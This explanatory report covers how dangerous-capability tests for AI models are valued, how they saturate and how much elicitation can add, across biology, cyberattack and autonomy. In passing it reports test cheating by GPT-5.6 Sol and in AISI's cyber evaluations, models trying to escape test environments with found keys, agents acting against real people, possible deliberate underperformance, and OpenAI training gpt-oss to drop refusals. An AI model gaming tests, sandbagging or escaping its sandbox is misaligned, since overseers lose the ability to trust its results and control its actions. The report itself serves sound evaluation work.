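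| Runs | Value of all the runs | Added by the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.87 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.31 | 0.44 |

If each run cost 0.5, a single run would be a waste of money, two would break even, and five would be best. A manager who stopped testing because the first run made no difference would have stopped too early.

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, so if more information is worth anything, its marginal value must rise over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the result and explain why it holds. With no information, the decision-maker takes the same action whatever signal arrives.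 A tiny amount of information makes some signals slightly more likely when the model is dangerous and others slightly less likely. But the probabilities must still add up to one and the action has hardly changed, so the small gains and losses cancel out. A sensible decision-maker therefore gathers a fair amount of this kind of information or none.

Chade and Schlee cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that the value of each further observation eventually declines if there are finitely many possible actions and states of the world. In the developer's case, the value of each further run must eventually decline, because all the runs together can never be worth more than 7.

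Chade and Schlee call their conditions strong, and two of their exceptions are important for AI testing. The first is a decision-maker who is exactly undecided, as the developer is at a prior of 10%. Even a test barely better than a coin toss is then worth something, because any result would settle the decision. The second is evidence that is rare but conclusive. Suppose the prior is 5%, so the developer plans to leave the safeguards off, and it hires a hacker for a day. The hacker has a 10% chance of using a model over the threshold to produce an attack that everyone agrees settles the question, and no chance with a model under it. Even this first day of testing is worth 0.45, which is 5% × 10% × the 90 units that the developer saves by paying for safeguards instead of a catastrophe.

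The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that, for a natural class of measures, returns never rise if the decision-maker can always choose the most useful information of a given amount. Part of the reason is that someone who can't run a strong test every time can run it occasionally. In the example, one run of the 70% test on every model is worth nothing. Running the 95% test on one model in ten, picked at random, is worth 0.53 per model on average, even though it provides less information overall by Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Few people would want to choose at random which dangerous models get a proper test, but the calculation is a good argument against spreading a budget so thinly that no model gets a test strong enough to affect a decision. Whitmeyer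 also considers the opposite case, in which the decision-maker gets the least useful information of a given amount, and finds that the first small amount is almost always worthless. Real evaluators presumably fall somewhere between the two.

### How likely tests are to detect a crossing

The sensitivity of a test, so far taken as given, depends on how many tests the evaluators have built and how severe a danger each one can detect. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a simple mathematical model of this relationship.

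The calculation uses a single scale of severity, y, for all dangers, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. Each AI model has a true level on the scale that nobody can observe directly. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Tests above an AI model's true level never detect danger, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

The tests are better at some levels than at others, and the test sensitivity rate, r(y), describes how good they are at each one. To find the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold, cut the stretch between the threshold and the model's true level into thin slices. In a slice of width dy, the tests detect the danger with probability r(y)dy and miss it with probability 1 − r(y)dy. If the slices are independent, the chance of missing it in every slice is the product of all these probabilities. As the slices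 get thinner, the product approaches exp(−K), where K is the total of r(y) over the whole stretch. So:

chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − exp(−K)

A K of 1 gives a 63% chance of detection, 2 gives 86%, 3 gives 95%, and 4 gives 98%. If K grows in proportion to spending, which Bova and colleagues suggest as a simple starting point, the first unit of spending adds 63 percentage points and the fourth adds about 3.

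K also depends on how far the model is past the threshold. If it has only just crossed, K is close to zero even with good tests, because sensitivity has accumulated over only a short range. There therefore tends to be a delay between the crossing and its detection, called the detection lag. Bova and colleagues compare two test suites, one four times as sensitive as the other, for a threshold at level 5 and AI systems that become more dangerous by one level per time step. The expected lag is 0.5 steps with the stronger suite and 1.5 with the weaker one. Even the weaker suite has less than a 10% chance of missing the crossing by the time systems reach level 10.

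The weaker suite does that well only because it keeps testing at the same rate at every level. When Bova and colleagues let sensitivity collapse above level 6, as might happen if nobody had paid for harder tests, the weaker suite's chance of missing the crossing rose to 40%. Its expected lag fell slightly, to 1.27 steps, because the lag counts only detected crossings, and many that would have been detected late were now missed entirely. When they also moved the threshold up into the poorly tested range, both suites missed it more than 80% of the time.

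Bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true level. If r(y) has the same value k at every level, the estimate settles about 1/k below the truth, which is half a level when k is 2 and two levels when k is 0.5. If the tests thin out at higher levels, the gap keeps growing as models improve, while the estimate barely moves. This would look like slower growth in dangerous capabilities to anyone watching only the estimate.

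Bova and colleagues use bias and lag to argue for dividing a fixed testing budget between levels near the current frontier and more severe ones. An evaluator who tests only near the current estimate falls further behind, because the estimate is already too low and each new forecast starts from it. But an evaluator who tests only at a distant threshold can't see models approaching it, and may conclude there is no danger and cut the testing budget, or find that a model has crossed the threshold before anyone has prepared a response. If evaluators could forecast progress exactly, they could spend the whole budget at and just below the next model's level. Since they can't, testing at both the frontier and more severe levels helps protect against forecasting errors. Bova and colleagues also warn against delay, because an evaluator who starts late must build the same tests in less time, with less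 idea of where on the scale to aim them.

### Looking for a warning or for reassurance

The formula gives the chance of detecting a danger, and the earlier calculation gives the value of detecting one. The table below combines them, using the same invented costs. It assumes that K is the same for every model over the threshold and that there are no false positives.

| K | Chance of detection | Value at a 5% prior | Value at a 30% prior |
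|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 86% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.4 | 6.5 |

At a prior of 5%, the developer will leave the safeguards off unless the tests detect the capability. Every detection saves 90 units, so the first unit of K is worth the most and the fourth is worth almost nothing. At a prior of 30%, the developer will apply the safeguards unless the test results lower the probability enough. With a K of 1, finding nothing still leaves a 13.6% chance that the model is over the capability threshold. The developer would still apply them, so the first unit is worth nothing and the second is worth the most.

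The tests and the detection curve are the same in both columns, so whether returns are diminishing depends on what the developer would do without the tests. A developer that has already applied precautionary safeguards is usually in the 30% column or beyond it. A few more cheap tests probably won't change that developer's decision, but a much more thorough set might.

### How far to trust the numbers

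Bova and colleagues admit that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They could not work out r(y) from the published results of real evaluations, including METR's tests of OpenAI's o1. METR reported how often o1 succeeded at 50 families of tasks, but evaluators rarely know how often their tests would reveal an ability that a model has. Their model's percentages are therefore better for comparing testing plans than for predicting how a particular plan will do.

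Independence is probably the most dangerous assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw, such as poor prompting or a model that deliberately underperforms, makes every test miss the danger. Then the chance of detection cannot exceed 80%, however large K is. At a 30% prior, a K of 4 is worth 1.2 instead of 6.5, and even unlimited testing of the same kind is worth only 1.6. The developer would gain much more from finding the flaw than from running the tests again. The table of repeated runs has the same weakness, since running one question set six times repeats whatever is wrong with the questions.

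Bova and colleagues leave out false positives to keep the mathematics simple. The omission matters more as the number of tests grows, because their estimate is the highest level that any test reports. If 50 independent tests each have a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Evaluators who get used to false alarms may explain away a real warning. The paper lists such motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing and suggests it is common when a deadline is close.

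A single scale of danger is convenient but hard to defend. A new model might save experts far more time than the last one did while the plans they write with it remain just as unlikely to work, and it isn't obvious how much higher on the scale the new model should be. Bova and colleagues think the greatest risks come from combinations of abilities, such as long-term planning together with scheming, and they leave the extension to several related scales as an open question. Until that question is answered, a model could stay below the threshold on every separate test and still be dangerous.

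The prior is also uncertain. The 30% is somebody's judgement, because there is no record of many similar models from which to count how many were over the threshold. Two colleagues who disagree about whether the 95% test is worth 5 units may be disagreeing about whether the prior is 30% or 70%, and they would do better to argue about that directly. Whitmeyer also considers a decision-maker who accepts a range of priors instead of one number and judges each option by its worst case. If the range runs from 5% to 70%, this person keeps the safeguards on and gives the 95% test no value, since at 70% it isn't good enough to justify removing them. This is cautious, but it lets the highest prior strongly influence which tests get funded.

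The calculation also assumes that one party makes the decision and bears all its costs. Suppose the developer would bear only 20 of the 100 units of harm, and the public would bear the rest. At a 30% prior, the developer's expected loss from leaving the safeguards off is 6, less than the 10 it costs to apply them, so it leaves them off. With the 95% test, it would apply them after a positive result and save 2.5 on average. Counting everyone's costs, the same test would save 25.3. A developer can therefore be right that further testing isn't worth paying for, even when the public would find it worth the price. Competition makes this worse, because time spent on testing may let a rival release first. Chade and Schlee restrict their results to a single decision-maker and expect extending them to several would be difficult.

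Finally, the model must stay in use long enough for the result to matter. Suppose the 5.3 units from the 95% test would build up evenly over six months, and then a new model replaces this one. If the test takes three months and the developer keeps the safeguards on while it waits, the test is worth about 2.7 units. If the test takes six months, it is worth nothing for this model, although the result may still improve the prior for the next one. Positive results carry over better than negative ones, because a more capable successor can probably do whatever its predecessor could. Rerunning the old tests on the new model may not help much. In the main version of Bova and colleagues' model, a test that missed a danger in one AI system misses it again in the next, so the same suite provides new information only at levels of severity that no earlier system reached.

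## Checking whether a test still separates safer from more dangerous models

The calculations so far assumed that each test has a fixed accuracy, but a real test becomes less accurate as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates those below a capability threshold from those above it. A developer that keeps running a saturated test spends money on results it could have predicted.

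Suppose 99% of models over the threshold pass a biology quiz, and so do 90% of models under it. With a prior of 30%, 29.7 of every 100 models are over the threshold and pass, while 63 are under it and pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that a model is over the threshold from 30% to only 32%. A failure would lower it to about 4%, but only about 7 models in 100 fail.

The table below shows what happens with the same quiz as models under the threshold get better at it. The last column uses the earlier costs of 100 units for the harm and 10 for the safeguards.

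| Models under the threshold that pass | Chance that a model fails | Chance it is over, after a pass | Chance it is over, after a failure | Value of the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 68% | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 35% | 46% | 0.8% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7% | 32% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 99% | 1% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

At a 30% prior, the developer already plans to apply the safeguards, so the quiz can change its decision only when a model fails. A failure is good evidence of safety because a dangerous model would almost certainly know the biology in the quiz. But models have stopped failing, which is why saturation destroys rule-out evidence first. A pass is also weaker rule-in evidence in each row than in the one above, because more of the models that pass are harmless.

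A test can saturate well below 100%. If a tenth of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfect model will score about 90%. Running the test on a few older models that nobody considers dangerous is a better check than the score. If they do about as well as the new model, the test can't show that the new model is more dangerous.

### Biology

For a couple of years, developers could rely on their models' incompetence as a sign of safety. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the implicit argument that a model can't be much help with a bioweapon if it can't do well on a biology quiz. But models soon began to do well on these quizzes. LAB-Bench, the set of biology research questions that Anthropic later called saturated, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory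 instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts who could use the internet. Models also reached human level within a year on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search.

By December 2025, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT).

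The Virology Capabilities Test was meant to be more demanding. It covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that virologists usually pick up in the lab. *AI and biological risk* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers it substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench. But by 2025 models were outscoring expert virologists on this test too, and beating them at troubleshooting is more worrying than beating them at textbook questions. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai showed the best models' scores rising on every biology test that his team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was following.

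In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined whether developers' tests supported decisions like Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They concluded that published question sets were common but saturated quickly and had uncertain implications for biological risk. The existing evaluations also did not fully address the objections of people most sceptical that language models could contribute to a bioweapon. For example, a sceptic who thinks the laboratory work is the hard part has no reason to change their mind when a model's score on a question set rises from 80% to 95%.

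### Cyberattack

Public tests of hacking ability were also becoming too easy to tell models apart. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published in July 2026, David Slater of the security company Armadin said his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company thought these benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI red-teaming, so it has a commercial reason to disparage free tests, but Anthropic had reached a similar view. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post about the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

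That post quoted scores of nearly 100% on one benchmark, Cybench, and 66% on another, CyberGym, which seems to leave some room for improvement. The Cybench score is less impressive than it looks, because the model got credit for a task if any one of 30 attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 15% of them has a 99% chance of getting credit. This scoring method can't distinguish that model from one that nearly always succeeds. Scoring single attempts might make the test useful again without extra runs.

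The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking puzzles and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", a corporate network that a model needs 32 steps to take over and that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. Counting steps let AISI rank models long before any of them finished.

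AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap at least as large as that between the newer and earlier versions would appear by chance about a third of the time even if the two were equally good. The newer version also solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had solved it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

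AISI's collection of shorter tasks was closer to its limit. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI could still estimate how long a task the strongest models could handle only because it capped how much text they could process on each one. Without the cap, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate an estimate.

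AISI warned in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and it built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI did not expect any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026.

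AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, and the model solved it on the first use. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer," AISI's chief executive told *The Guardian*, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

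Zero Energy separated Sol from the Astra models perfectly, but evaluators need time and cost as well as success rate to tell which Astra model is better. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators who record these figures can keep comparing models for a while after they all start to succeed.

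A test that saturates on its first use can still be useful. Zero Energy produced rule-in evidence, because models took over a protected network that nobody had designed to be beatable. This came too late to change OpenAI's classification, since *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) had already announced in September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. But it informed others, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix security flaws within hours instead of days.

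AISI can conclude that the models could take over the simulated network once they had a route into it, but not that they could break into a well-defended company unnoticed. The models had no passwords, but a mistake in the router settings let them reach internal systems from the start. No security team was watching, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation.

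Some cyber tests still leave plenty of room for higher scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, compares Astra with Sol on three sets of tests. The "Atomic" set has narrow tasks, CyScenarioBench has long attacks with many stages, and FrontierCyber has challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
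|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |

Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on the network attack tests, but it solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges to Sol's 34. The evasion scores are well below the ceiling but don't separate the two models either. Perhaps Astra is no better at evasion, or perhaps half the tasks are easy for both models and the other half are too hard for both. Testing a much weaker model and a skilled human on these tasks would help show which explanation is right.

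Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges, so the test seems likely to remain useful for at least another generation of models. However, Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. Since these predictions were a poor guide to Sol's results, the Elite challenges may be closer to solvable than their label implies.

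### Autonomy and AI research

METR measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the crossing point depends on a few of the longest tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

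METR had already tried to fix this. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set "now nearly saturated".

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

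| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting the attempts as failures makes sense if Sol cheated because it couldn't do the task honestly, but it understates Sol's ability if Sol cheated because cheating was quicker. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

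METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This conclusion seems plausible, but METR's own test did little to support it, and an outside evaluator that has to rely on the developer's scores is a less independent check. Cheating is also a problem for AISI, which reported in July that it had found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

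By February, most of Anthropic's automated evaluations no longer provided "useful evidence for ruling out" the next level of autonomy, according to the system card quoted in gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026). Anthropic instead went ahead on the basis of a staff survey, as Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* points out, and METR later found that evidence insufficient. Developers tend to fall back on opinion when a test saturates and they have no replacement ready, and outsiders can check a survey much less easily than a test score.

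### Retire, repair or replace

The simplest response is to retire the test. This is sensible once every believable result would lead to the same decision, as long as the developer announces the retirement and says what evidence will replace the test. A test that is too easy for the strongest models may still be useful for weaker ones. AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 cyber tasks and on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on the range as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI therefore has good reason to keep using the range to track how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

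Repairing a test is worth trying when evaluators can identify its faults. They can correct bad answers, block a way of cheating and rerun the affected tasks. A full evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, including human review of suspicious runs, so repeating part of it takes little work compared with writing dozens of new tasks. Evaluators can also replace old material that a model may have seen in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post based on OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The new flaws may simply be harder to exploit, but the rebuilt test, unlike the original, has room to measure further improvement.

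Limiting how much text a model can process, as AISI does, is another way to repair a test. The limit keeps scores below the ceiling and comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. The scores can show a trend, but they're a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe, because an attacker can let the model process more text.

Building a harder test takes long enough that evaluators have to design it for future models. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length slightly more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. A range made for tasks twice as long as current models can complete would therefore be out of date on the day it was ready. To last another year, it would need tasks about twelve times as long.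 Even that may not be enough, because models released after February improved faster than the estimate implied, and length is only a rough guide to difficulty. A test that every current model fails is still useful in the meantime, because those failures provide rule-out evidence.

The other option is a more realistic test, which comes closer to the harm itself. The blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a dispute that knowledge quizzes can't settle. Some people see a top score as a sign that a model could teach terrorists, while others say the model only repeats what anyone could find on Google. In cybersecurity, realistic tests can also bring immediate benefits. During Irregular's testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and other products, and Irregular is reporting them to the companies and projects responsible.

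However, realistic cyber tests are harder to contain. Slater described models trying to get out of the test environment with whatever access keys they could find. AISI disclosed that during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its testing and acknowledges that more work remains. Anyone running a realistic test therefore also needs to isolate it properly, watch what the models do, and stop the test if something goes wrong.

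Testing for a danger can remain useful after a particular test is saturated. The cyber record mostly supports this. AISI built Zero Energy after The Last Ones became too easy, and Irregular already had a test that most models were nowhere near finishing. But further testing helps only if a replacement is available before the decision and its result could still make a difference. METR had no reliable replacement for its longest tasks when it had to judge Sol, and in biology the replacement would probably have to be a trial with people.

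A replacement is also unnecessary if models pass the old test because they are over the threshold. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", meaning that developers would no longer be able to argue that their models are safe on the grounds that they can't do dangerous things. That argument has failed for Astra and cyberattack, so OpenAI now has more to learn from testing its safeguards, for instance by having people devise strategies that a model might use to evade its monitors. A new hacking test would help OpenAI mainly if it could reveal a danger that the existing safeguards don't cover.

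## Checking how much capability better elicitation would still find

A low score on a hard test can mean that the model can't do the tasks, or that the evaluators didn't find a way to get it to do them. Success is much easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can. Test results therefore give a lower bound on the model's ability. To rule out a danger, a developer needs an upper bound, meaning evidence that nobody it is worried about could get the model over the threshold.

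A model's measured capability can be far below what better elicitation would find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws in one test. When other researchers put the same model into a better scaffold (software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools), it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts.

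### What each method costs

| Method | What evaluators do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reword the task, show examples, suggest working in steps | Staff time |
| Tools and scaffolding | Provide a command line or browser, and software to manage long jobs | Skilled engineering |
| Repeated attempts | Run the task many times and keep the best result | Computing, in proportion to the number of attempts |
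| Larger budgets | Let the model work for longer on each attempt | Computing and waiting |
| Further training | Train the model to stop refusing, or to get better at that kind of task | Data, specialists and sometimes a great deal of computing |

According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation methods can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power. But extra effort can also make results worse. When METR (2024) compared scaffolds on the same version of GPT-4, two popular public ones did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple one. It therefore makes sense to check for a broken setup before trying anything elaborate. AISI gives its researchers a checklist that includes fixing obvious failures first, running a small pilot, and recording what didn't work so that colleagues don't try it again.

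Computing can be cheap. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. The total grows when evaluators repeat this for every model, scaffold and token limit.

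### Reading an effort curve

An effort curve plots a model's score against the effort used to get it, measured in units such as tokens, attempts or days of training. If the curve is still rising when testing ends, the final score is a lower bound on the model's capability. If it has levelled off, more of the same kind of effort probably won't raise the score.

A model that gains the same amount from every doubling of its token budget can look as if it is reaching a plateau on an ordinary chart. Suppose it solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 35% with 2 million and 40% with 4 million. The curve seems to flatten because the second gain of five points took twice as many extra tokens as the first. But if each doubling keeps adding five points, someone who can afford 64 million tokens will solve 60%. Plotting the budget on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling the same width, turns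 the curve into a straight line. AISI found roughly this pattern in its cyber tasks. Each extra dollar bought a smaller gain, but the tests were still far from the models' limits.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) defines weak remaining growth more exactly. Growth is weak if, over the last doubling of tokens, the score rose at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, which means the doubling added less than 0.3 points. In the invented example, the last doubling added 5 points.

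Even a real plateau can have several causes. The model may have reached the limit of its ability or the test's maximum score, or a time limit may have cut off its runs. It may also have gained all it can from one method when another would still help. For example, McFadyen and colleagues found that longer runs added almost nothing on HealthBench, a set of difficult medical questions. But when they divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one passing answer rose from 50% to 78%. To get the full benefit, a user would have to recognise the best of the ten answers.

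After finding a plateau, evaluators should change the method and see whether the score starts to rise again. Evaluators commonly report a model's score at its plateau, but METR (2026) points out that this doesn't work if there is no plateau. In that case, METR suggests reporting how quickly the score rises with spending.

### What a hundred failures can rule out

Repeated attempts are the only elicitation method whose effect is simple to calculate. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and a 63% chance in 100. An evaluator who stops after five failed attempts could easily miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

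An evaluator who sees no success in n attempts can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is higher than about 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

If a model's success rate could be as high as 3%, an attacker with 100 attempts could have up to a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that this attacker has no more than a 5% chance, the evaluator needs about 5,800 failures in a row. At $10 a run, that would cost $58,000 for one task. A large developer can afford this for a few critical tasks but probably not for hundreds.

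The limit also applies only to the setup that produced the failures. With a new scaffold, a longer budget or a different prompt, the evaluator has to start counting failures again.

Attackers benefit from repetition only if they can tell which attempt worked. METR cites earlier research in which methods for choosing among many answers stopped improving after several hundred answers, unless a program could check them. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models answer repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. Attackers can usually get such feedback quickly in hacking but rarely in biology, so an evaluator should give the model whatever feedback the attacker would have.

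### Where the measured curves flattened

In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with up to 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had levelled off by that limit. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR's better prompts, tools and selection among possible actions raised it only to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it wasn't easy to make a competently trained model dramatically more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

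Later evidence went against that conclusion for hacking. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, a hundred times METR's limit in 2024.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared different kinds of task. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public tests, making five attempts at each task with feedback and five without, and added AISI's existing results from two cyber tests. The gains below are averages across models, measured from the top of the usual budget range.

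| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None of six |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| TerminalBench: command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| FrontierMath: mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
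| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten |
| AISI's range, The Last Ones | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The cyber result is more convincing because none of the ten models had levelled off on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, apparently because the oldest could get no further and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

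AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person one minute and millions for a task that would take an hour, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the past year, the growth trend in this length was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI's estimate that the length doubles every 4.7 months used the lower limit, so a cap that keeps a test from saturating can also hide how quickly the danger is growing.

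There is some evidence that the gains from using more tokens eventually stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examines. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks. But if the plateau lies beyond the largest budget tested, knowing that it exists doesn't help an evaluator who has to report a number now.

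### What intensive training added

The clearest comparison of light and intensive elicitation comes from OpenAI. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained versions to do better at biology and at hacking.

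In biology the difference was large. The normal model scored zero on one set of long written questions because it refused to answer them, and after training it scored above human experts. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for that skill. Using the model's most common answer from many attempts didn't help either.

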